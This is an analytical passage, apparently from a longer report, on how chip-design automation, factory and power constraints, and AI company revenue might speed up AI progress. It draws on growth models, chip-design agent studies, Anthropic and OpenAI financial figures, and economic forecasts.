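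Tadepalli estimates capability returns by combining METR's finding that time horizons double every four to seven months with data on how long tasks take people. The estimate is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency returns. Both tests are met in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%. This suggests that slow growth in the efficiency of each chip is more likely to hold back software research than the spread of automation is.

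The result seems to hold under the stricter view of weak links. Replacing Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, with the rest of the estimate unchanged, lowers capability returns to about 1.9, which is still above efficiency returns. But the model counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation needed for experiments and training. If that is scarce, a loop that passes both tests could still fade.

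The software figures also strengthen the case for including hardware. With efficiency returns so close to 1, a steady supply of better chips would ease the tighter of Tadepalli's two limits. Tadepalli keeps hardware fixed because the kind of intelligence explosion people worry about might be too fast for chips to respond, not because better chips would add little acceleration.

Nobody has a comparable measurement for hardware research. Weak links probably matter more there than in software, because people or machines must make and test physical prototypes. Weak links matter most for the economic channel, which depends on care work, construction and many other jobs that AI can't do from a data centre.

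### Why crossing the threshold gives no date

In simulations by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, a higher sum does not always mean an earlier singularity. Full software automation has a sum of 1.33 and takes six years to reach a singularity. Automating 20% of every sector has a higher sum, 1.51, but takes nine years. The likely reason is that automating software research speeds up algorithms, which improve faster than chips to begin with.

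A loop's date depends on both its strength and its starting pace. The next table uses the research equation to compare two separate loops, assuming full automation and no loss from working in parallel. The software loop has an r of 1.25, and its first doubling takes one year. The hardware loop has an r of 5, and its first doubling takes two and a half years, in line with the past trend in computation per dollar.

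| Doublings completed | Software loop | Hardware loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 7 | 4.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 11 | 6.0 years | 5.9 years |

Hardware has four times the returns of software, but it doesn't overtake software until the eleventh doubling, a 2,000-fold improvement. After about four years and ten months, software has doubled seven times and hardware three times. A forecast for a milestone within four or five years would therefore depend mainly on the software loop, even before adding time to manufacture the chips. A loop just above the threshold can also accelerate slowly. With an r of 1.05 and a first doubling of one year, the equations take about 31 years to reach infinity.

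The equations also leave out generation time, the time a loop takes to complete one cycle. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress can still be very fast if the cycle has a fixed minimum length. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, which the form of the usual research equation rules out. Software developers might cut their cycle to days, but chip designers can't if they need a factory to make each new generation.

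## How soon could better and more chips arrive?

Unlike a better algorithm, a better chip design adds computing power only once factories have made the chips and data centres are running them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* focuses on software partly because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. The delay depends on whether an existing factory can make the new chips or a new factory is needed.

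### From an idea to an installed chip

Architects first decide what a chip should compute and how its parts fit together. Engineers turn the plan into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what each circuit does in every clock cycle, and run simulations to check that it works. Design software then converts the RTL into logic gates and wires and arranges them in a layout. The finished layout goes to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which work like stencils for printing each layer of the chip, and processes the silicon wafers. Other plants package the chips with their memory and connections, and operators install them in data centres.

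| Stage | Time | Would faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL, verification and layout | 18 to 36 months | Mostly, although simulations take time to run |
| Masks, wafer processing and testing | 5 months (illustrative) | Slightly |
| Packaging | 1 month (illustrative) | Slightly |
| Installation | 3 months (illustrative) | Partly, through better planning |
| Replacing half the installed chips | About 2 years at constant output | Only by raising output |
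| Building and equipping a new factory | 2 to 5 years | Planning yes, construction much less |

The design time comes from *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), which describes how teams of hundreds develop a leading-edge chip. The paper gives no source for the figure, and its authors' company, Verkor, builds AI agents for chip design, so the company benefits if the current process looks slow. The three illustrative times are assumed round numbers that add up to nine months. The replacement time follows from GATE's assumption that 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year, and the factory time is the range in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

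Even the design stage involves a lot of waiting for computers. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experts revising a layout for weeks, with standard software taking many hours, and sometimes over a day, to evaluate each version. According to Krishna and colleagues, verification is often estimated to take more than half of design spending, because nobody can fix a manufactured chip with a software update.

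A serious bug found after tape-out can force a re-spin, in which the factory makes new masks and processes new wafers. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks for the newest manufacturing technology costs more than $30 million. Based on the allowances in the table, a re-spin also adds about five months. AI that catches more bugs before tape-out would therefore save factory time as well as engineers' time, even if it didn't speed up the factory.

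AI would save less time on new factories. It could design the building and plan the construction sooner, but builders would still have to put it up, and suppliers would have to make and deliver the equipment. The staff would then need trial batches to learn how to make working chips reliably, and each batch takes months to process.

### AlphaChip and the layout stage

Google has used AI for part of chip layout for several years. A chip contains dozens of blocks, and Google's AlphaChip system does floorplanning, which means placing a block's large components, such as its memories, so that wires are short and signals arrive on time. AlphaChip places components one at a time, receives a score for the result, and improves with practice. Mirhoseini (2021) reported in *Nature* that the method produced floorplans in under six hours, compared with months for human experts.

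Google later reported results from its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). On the TPU v5e, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. On the later Trillium chip, it placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the system with faster design cycles and better chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics by AlphaChip's developers, says Google also used AlphaChip for its Axion data centre processors. Google did the measuring itself in all these cases and compared AlphaChip with its own engineers.

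Independent tests have been less favourable. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; updated November 2025) tested AlphaChip on three public chip designs in three manufacturing technologies, against human experts, a commercial tool, and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that tries random changes and keeps mostly the good ones.

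AlphaChip gave better timing than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases, but simulated annealing gave shorter wires in seven. Human experts, who took less than 12 hours per design, beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the two larger designs. The commercial tool had the shortest wires in all but one case. On one large design, the tool finished in about 20 minutes, while AlphaChip took 64 hours on much more hardware.

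AlphaChip's developers had complained that an earlier version of this test skipped the system's pre-training, used too little computing power and relied on old manufacturing technologies. Cheng and colleagues responded by using Google's released pre-trained model, doubling the suggested number of training rounds and adding a 7-nanometre technology. They still couldn't test the system on TPU blocks, and they chose to test the method published in 2021 without a later option that combines it with another placement technique. Google hasn't released all of its data and code. Google and DeepMind didn't provide any benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

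Given the dispute, Google's use of AlphaChip in commercial chips is good evidence that the layouts work, but poor evidence that they are better than what the best conventional tools could produce. Shorter wires also don't directly produce more computation. A 6.2% reduction in wire length on 25 blocks could improve speed and power use a little, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the growth of computation per dollar.

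### Agents that design whole processors

Language-model agents can cover more stages of chip design than AlphaChip, because they can write RTL, run the design software and respond to its results. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes agents that split two simple processors into parts and wrote code and tests for each. Engineers guided the agents, especially in debugging. Mohammed loaded one processor onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

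Verkor's agent did more without help. In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported that it had gone from a 219-word specification to the layout of a small processor in 12 hours. It checked its work against a standard simulator of the processor's instructions. The design software estimated a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz target, and a benchmark score close to that of a laptop chip from 2011. The agent once wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the hardware's slowest signal path. Krishna and colleagues concluded that such systems still need experienced architects to guide them.

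Some people in the industry objected that the agent's underlying models had probably seen open processor designs in their training data. Verkor's next project partly answers this objection. In about 80 hours, an improved version of the agent designed a chip that runs TurboQuant, a memory compression method for which Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware. The agent fitted the design to an FPGA, but a shortage of simulation servers limited its tests of the full language model to 64 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, while real uses can involve many thousands.

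*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured improvement. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, set agents to work on BOOM, an open processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. In each round, agents examined several parts of the processor, proposed one change to each, wrote the RTL and tested the result. Other agents worked on the slowest signal paths, which limit clock speed. After less than a month, the processor completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle and had a 27% faster clock, which made it 2.34 times as fast overall.

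Cui and colleagues kept the tests in an environment that the agents couldn't change, and checked the final design on more than 30 trillion instructions. But the clock speed is an estimate for a very old 130-nanometre technology. In a commercial 16-nanometre technology, the slowest path was about 14% longer than in the original processor. If the 1.85-fold gain in instructions per cycle carried over in full, the new design would be about 1.6 times as fast as the original (1.85/1.14), rather than 2.34 times.

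Confidentiality rules kept the agents from seeing any results for the commercial technology, so a chip maker that gave its own agents these results might do better. But the features the agents added came from earlier research, and open academic processors lag behind commercial ones. The agents were therefore catching up with known techniques, which is easier than improving the best existing chips.

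It also shows that much of the work is waiting for evaluation, which took up most of each 41-hour round. The simulations took twice as long by the end because the design had grown. Faster agents would barely shorten such a round. Skipping the slow checks would be worse than waiting for them. An earlier version of the design, which the agents had optimised without regard to clock speed, completed 74% more instructions per cycle than the original, but its slowest path was 2.5 times as long, so it was about 30% slower overall.

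People still direct some of these projects closely. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, suggested major design directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and verification. The developers measured performance on an FPGA board. In all of these agent projects, the developers checked their own results, and the evidence comes from simulations, design software or FPGAs, which are much easier tests than a finished commercial chip.

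### A faster stage is not an automated share of research

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including 3 months for layout, and another 9 months to make and install. If AI did the layout instantly, the chip would arrive after 30 months instead of 33, a reduction of only 9%.

The automation share in the growth models covers all hardware research, including materials, manufacturing processes, factory equipment, memory and packaging as well as chip design. If design were half of all hardware research and layout an eighth of design, fully automating layout would give a share of about 6%. That is far below the 20% at which hardware research alone could sustain accelerating growth in the calculations by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

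A shorter design process also doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with AI agents will be able to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months. Suppose this cuts design time from 24 months to 6. If a company already works on several generations of chips in parallel, each arrives 18 months earlier, but the gap between generations stays the same. Progress gets a one-time boost and then continues at its old rate, unless the agents also find larger improvements. But if each generation has to wait for lessons from the previous one, the full cycle shrinks from 33 months to 15, making progress more than twice as fast.

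Engineers can load a new design onto an existing FPGA instead of waiting for a factory to make a new chip, but the design performs worse. Verkor's agent designed two versions of an encryption circuit, and Krishna and colleagues report speeds of over 400 gigabits a second for the 7-nanometre version, according to design software, and over 100 for the FPGA version. There would also have to be enough FPGAs, because making more requires a factory.

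### Software, then chip designs, then factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three types of intelligence explosion, driven by software alone, by software and chip technology, or by software, chip technology and chip production. These three feedback loops would probably begin to matter in that order.

AI that can do software research could start improving itself at once, although training a new model can take three months or more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that a software loop could start and finish within months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Improving chip designs takes at least another nine months, using the allowances above, plus the time spent on the design itself. Building more factories takes years, and AI needs robots to do it.

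*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is about how fast robots could expand industry. Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could also control robots. A $30,000 robot that worked 24 hours a day, replacing one $30-an-hour worker at a time, would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder then used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Assuming no new technology, he calculated how fast an economy could grow if it made its own robot workers and reinvested everything it produced. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

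Those figures are for an economy that already has a large stock of robots. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors would first bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, and factories might employ more people for a while.

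Binder also argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't prevent the expansion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The argument works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but it is less convincing for chip production, where a few highly specialised jobs could hold back a factory until someone is trained to do them.

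### Memory, power and factory equipment

An AI chip needs memory to supply it with data, electricity to run it and specialised machines to make it. A shortage of any of these limits how much computing power new chips can add.

Memory was already in short supply in May 2026, according to Krishna and colleagues. TurboQuant eases the shortage by making the KV cache 4.3 times smaller. This cache is the data a language model stores about the text it is processing. Google announced the method on March 24, 2026, and Verkor published its chip design on May 7, just over six weeks later. Software and chip design can therefore stretch the existing memory supply much faster than new factories can add to it. But the method doesn't compress the model's parameters, and no compression method can be repeated indefinitely.

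Electricity supply takes longer to expand. In Binder's transition from today's economy, power generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. According to 80,000 Hours, production of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year. If the number of chips in use grew at that rate for four years, there would be 16 times as many chips but only twice as much electricity. Chips that used 2% of all electricity at the start would then use 16%, unless new designs needed less power. That share is possible, but AI would have to take power from other uses, and a few more years of such growth would require much more efficient chips.

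Factory equipment is the hardest limit to assess. Only a few suppliers make the machines used to produce advanced chips, and they would have to expand their own factories first. Binder's model of the transition has only 71 sectors, too few to show a shortage of one essential machine when other machinery is plentiful. His estimate could therefore be right for industry as a whole but too fast for chips.

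AI could also increase the output of existing factories. If it raised the share of working chips on each wafer from 60% to 75%, output would rise by a quarter with no new equipment. This would probably be AI's first effect on chip production, but a large gain of this kind is possible only once, because the share can't exceed 100%.

### A dated example

Suppose that AI becomes able to do most chip research at the start of year 0, and that its first design doubles the computation per chip at the same price. Manufacture, packaging and installation take nine months, with no re-spin. After that, every new chip uses the AI's design, and operators retire 30% of the chips in use each year. This example leaves out ordinary improvements.

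In the fast case, the design takes 6 months and the number of chips in use keeps doubling every year. In the middle case, the design also takes 6 months but factories are full, so new chips only replace old ones. In the slow case, factories are full and the design takes 24 months. The table shows the average computation per installed chip, where 1 is the starting level.

| Time since AI could do most chip research | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
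|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The first AI-designed chips start running after 15 months in the fast and middle cases and after 33 months in the slow one. The average chip improves much sooner in the fast case because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. But for the first few years, the growth in the number of chips would have to come from factories already under construction in year 0.

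If builders start a factory in year 0 because of the new AI, it opens two to five years later. Its first chips begin work about nine months after that, or roughly 2.75 to 5.75 years after construction starts. Robots could shorten this delay for later factories, but they have to be built first.

The example is too pessimistic in that AI that had been doing a smaller part of chip research before year 0 would already have better designs on the way. It also includes only one improved generation. In the fast and middle cases, AI could start a second design after 6 months and have it running after 21 months, though it couldn't learn from the first chips in use. The assumed doubling may be too generous, because commercial chips leave less room for easy improvements than the Berkeley processor did. A one-year takeoff would end before any of these chips are running, whatever the size of the gain.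 A three-year takeoff could end with the average chip anywhere from hardly better to almost twice as good.

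## Does AI already finance its own growth?

A chip factory opens years after someone decides to pay for it. The money can come from AI companies' revenue and from investors who expect profits later, and this company-level form of the economic channel already operates. Money could eventually also come from a larger world economy, but this economy-wide form requires AI to raise total output, which it has hardly done so far.

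### Revenue and the cost of computing

The best figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. That spending fell from two dollars for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 55 cents a year later.

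Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to the end of September was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That implies about $17 billion for the third quarter, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the operating loss for that quarter at $567 million. Over the nine months, the operating loss was less than 4% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's running costs. The company also had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

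OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, so its figures come from unnamed people. Its third-quarter revenue was US$10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and PYMNTS relays an operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, revenue covered just under half of OpenAI's costs. The two companies count revenue differently, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

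Reports also disagree about OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors it was about $50 billion. The higher figure would require about $5.8 billion of sales in September, more than half the quarter's total, so the lower one is easier to believe. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

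Business adoption explains much of Anthropic's growth. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. These figures measure spending, which may differ from what businesses gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI can evidently generate a lot of revenue before it adds much to GDP.

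### Investors pay for the expansion

Covering current costs is easier than paying for the next generation of data centres. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is about twice its total revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing with six partners over a decade, and it must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitments average about $50 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of $18 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, would cover the average payment but leave much less for everything else.

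Some of the money that suppliers invest in Anthropic returns to them when Anthropic buys their products. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion, and Anthropic will pay it about $114.5 billion. The chip maker Nvidia planned to buy $10 billion of shares in the November sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. These investments make sense only if the suppliers expect Anthropic's own customers to pay it eventually.

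Companies with large profits from other businesses are raising outside money too. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale and that SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

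| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Confirmed in a filing |
| Anthropic compute and infrastructure costs, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | Confirmed in a filing |
| OpenAI revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic computing contracts, over about ten years | More than $500 billion | Committed, mostly not yet spent |
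| Google fundraising for AI | $80 billion | Planned in June 2026 |
| Meta share sale | Up to $95 billion | Planned |

Investors pay in advance for capabilities they expect, so this money arrives sooner than revenue would, but it can also be withdrawn faster. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its financial details. Its shares then rose by more than a third on their first day of trading. A model that ties compute to current revenue alone would leave out the size of this funding and how quickly it can change.

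### What a compute slowdown would cost

The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model both assume that compute growth will slow, so their dates depend partly on whether this money keeps coming. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate the effect of a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two ways in which compute lengthens time horizons. A larger training run produces a more capable model directly, and more compute for experiments produces better algorithms. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

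growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, about 0.45 on their estimate, and r is the returns to research. If e and r stay constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth, whatever their values.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for model family and benchmark. The largest models fell a little below the line. The researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

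The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending up to 2030, then continues the growth rate of the final year. It also assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

With this slowdown, AI with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives two years later than it would if the trend continued, and AI with a one-month horizon at the same reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after 2028. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by one year and a milestone due in 2033 by five.

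With human researchers added as a separate input, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if e declines as compute increases, an assumption that fits the largest models better, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

The dates are already outdated because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time they assume. Starting from the 14-hour horizon that AXRP discussed, AI would need 3.6 more doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours), which would take about 14 months at the recent pace. AI would then pass that milestone before the assumed slowdown began. The slowdown would still delay much longer horizons, such as the 125 years that Lifland thinks an Automated Coder needs.

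The equation also leaves out AI's own research work, because it treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR paper on time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow horizon growth only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

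### If revenue keeps compute growing

OpenAI's spending forecast included a guess about its revenue. If AI companies earn more than that, compute growth need not slow in 2028, and on the assumptions above the whole delay disappears. In the next few years, the only visible effect of the economic channel might therefore be that compute growth continues past the modeled slowdown.

In METR's simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year just after that. If the faster rate continued to the end of 2032, around the model's median date for 99% automation of AI research, compute would be 2.3 times the model's figure. With METR's middle exponent of 0.69, the extra compute would make software research about 1.8 times as fast by then.

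If computation per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, spending has to roughly double every year for compute to keep growing 2.6-fold a year. The next table starts from Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026 and keeps them at 55% of revenue.

| Year | Compute spending needed | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | $33 billion |
| 2028 | $72 billion | $130 billion |
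| 2030 | $290 billion | $520 billion |
| 2032 | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 2034 | $4.6 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had already reached the level this path requires for 2027. For the next year or two, shortages of power and memory may limit its compute more than money does. But by 2034, a single company would need revenue equal to about 7% of today's world output. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. After some point in the 2030s, compute can keep growing at this rate only if AI makes the economy much larger.

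Revenue could also fall short well before then. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow in October and November.

### Adding up the loops

Even if revenue can maintain the trend, that doesn't show that AI progress will keep speeding up by itself. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues apply the rule from the first section. They multiply the responses along each feedback loop, which they call elasticities, then add the loops together and check whether the total exceeds 1. For the software loop, the condition is

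returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when effective compute rises 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold. Each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

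The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The next table applies their method to other estimates.

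| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the software loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of a METR survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times (high end of the METR survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 15% | 1.0 |

Even these strengths may be too high, since engineers' labour is only one input to research. But averaging over 16 points hides any recent increase. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the current gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

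The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. For example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

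Their economic extension adds loops in which more capable AI brings in more money, which buys more compute. They don't calibrate it, because it requires five more elasticities, but a rough calculation can show how strong the economic response would have to be. Let y be the percentage by which a company's budget rises for each extra point of capability. If the effect of buying more data is left out, the condition becomes

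software loop + 6.5 × y + 6.5 × y × (compute's share of research spending) > 1

The second term represents larger training runs, and the third represents more compute for experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so compute's share might be two thirds. The economic terms then add up to about 11 × y. With the software loop at 0.56, the total reaches 1 if each point raises the budget by about 4%.

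Past revenue has risen much faster than that. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points, or about 15% per point. Doubling effective compute adds 4.5 points, and a gain of that size has accompanied a doubling of revenue. The added revenue could pay for the next doubling of compute.

This comparison makes the loop look stronger than it is. Some of the revenue growth would have happened without better models, because customers were getting used to AI or companies had more chips to serve them with. The extension also assumes that purchases of compute rise in proportion to income, but at Anthropic, revenue doubled almost four times in a year while compute costs doubled about twice. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, and compute spending doubled once for every two doublings of revenue, the economic loops would add 0.42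 and bring the total to 0.98, almost exactly the threshold.

A company's revenue could plausibly close the gap, at least for a while, but the calculation assumes constant chip prices. One company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but when they all try, much of the money goes into higher prices, as it does for GATE's investor. The condition also leaves out delays, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

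The economy-wide form is still far too weak. Executives in the earlier survey expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. Even if AI gained only 16 points in that time, output would rise by 0.05% per point, about one eightieth of what is needed to close the gap.

### How much faster might the economy grow?

Most experts don't expect the economy-wide channel to become strong within the next few decades either. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

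Participants forecast average annual growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave one forecast that took everything into account and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI also does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

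| Group | 2045–2049, everything considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These figures are medians. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecasts for rapid progress as growth of around 4% a year. If compute's share of output stayed the same, spending on compute after ten years would be only about 16% higher with 4% annual growth than with 2.5%. Doubling that spending every year would increase it about a thousandfold over the same period.

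The participants' main reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2029, but a weaker one for 2045–2049, when businesses would have had at least 15 years to adopt the AI in the rapid scenario. Weak links, the essential tasks that only people can do, would be a better reason for modest growth that late. But in the rapid scenario AI can do most cognitive and physical work by 2030, which would leave fewer such tasks.

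The median forecasts also leave out much of the respondents' uncertainty. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7%, and the typical AI expert gave the same chance to growth above 9.3%. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the rest might have answered differently. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but this made little difference.

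The survey's forecasts are for GDP, so they don't conflict with fast growth in AI companies' revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $118 billion a year at recent rates, or roughly 0.1% of world output, and their revenue could double several times while GDP grows at 4%. The forecasts matter more for the 2030s, when compute spending on the path above would reach several percent of world output. Once that share stopped rising, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, and at 4% a year it would take about 18 years to double.

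## How much does omission change the ten-year probability?

The results for the models described so far don't include ten-year probabilities with the hardware and economic channels switched on and off separately. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the channels matter. Its inputs are round numbers for illustration, not anyone's forecast.

### An illustration

Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires, and each extra order of magnitude available by the end of year 10 raises the probability of having reached transformative AI by 4 percentage points. Suppose also that at the start of year 6, AI becomes good enough to speed up hardware research and bring in much more money.

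Computation per dollar normally grows by 37% a year, or 0.137 orders of magnitude. If AI doubles that to 0.274 orders a year, five years of faster growth add an extra 5 × 0.137 = 0.68 orders by the end of year 10, which raises the ten-year probability by 2.7 percentage points. If better designs take two years to reach data centres, only three of those years count, and the gain falls to 0.41 orders, or 1.6 points.

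For the economic channel, suppose spending on the largest training run grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold) for the first five years. In a model without the channel, growth then falls to 0.1 orders a year (26%). If AI revenue instead keeps growth at 0.4 for the remaining five years, effective compute gains 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 orders, which adds 6 percentage points to the ten-year probability. Including the delayed hardware gain brings the total to 1.9 orders and 7.6 points, so a forecast of 20% that omitted both channels should have been almost 28%.

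The economic channel adds more than hardware research here, despite hardware's high returns, because money only has to keep an existing fast trend going.

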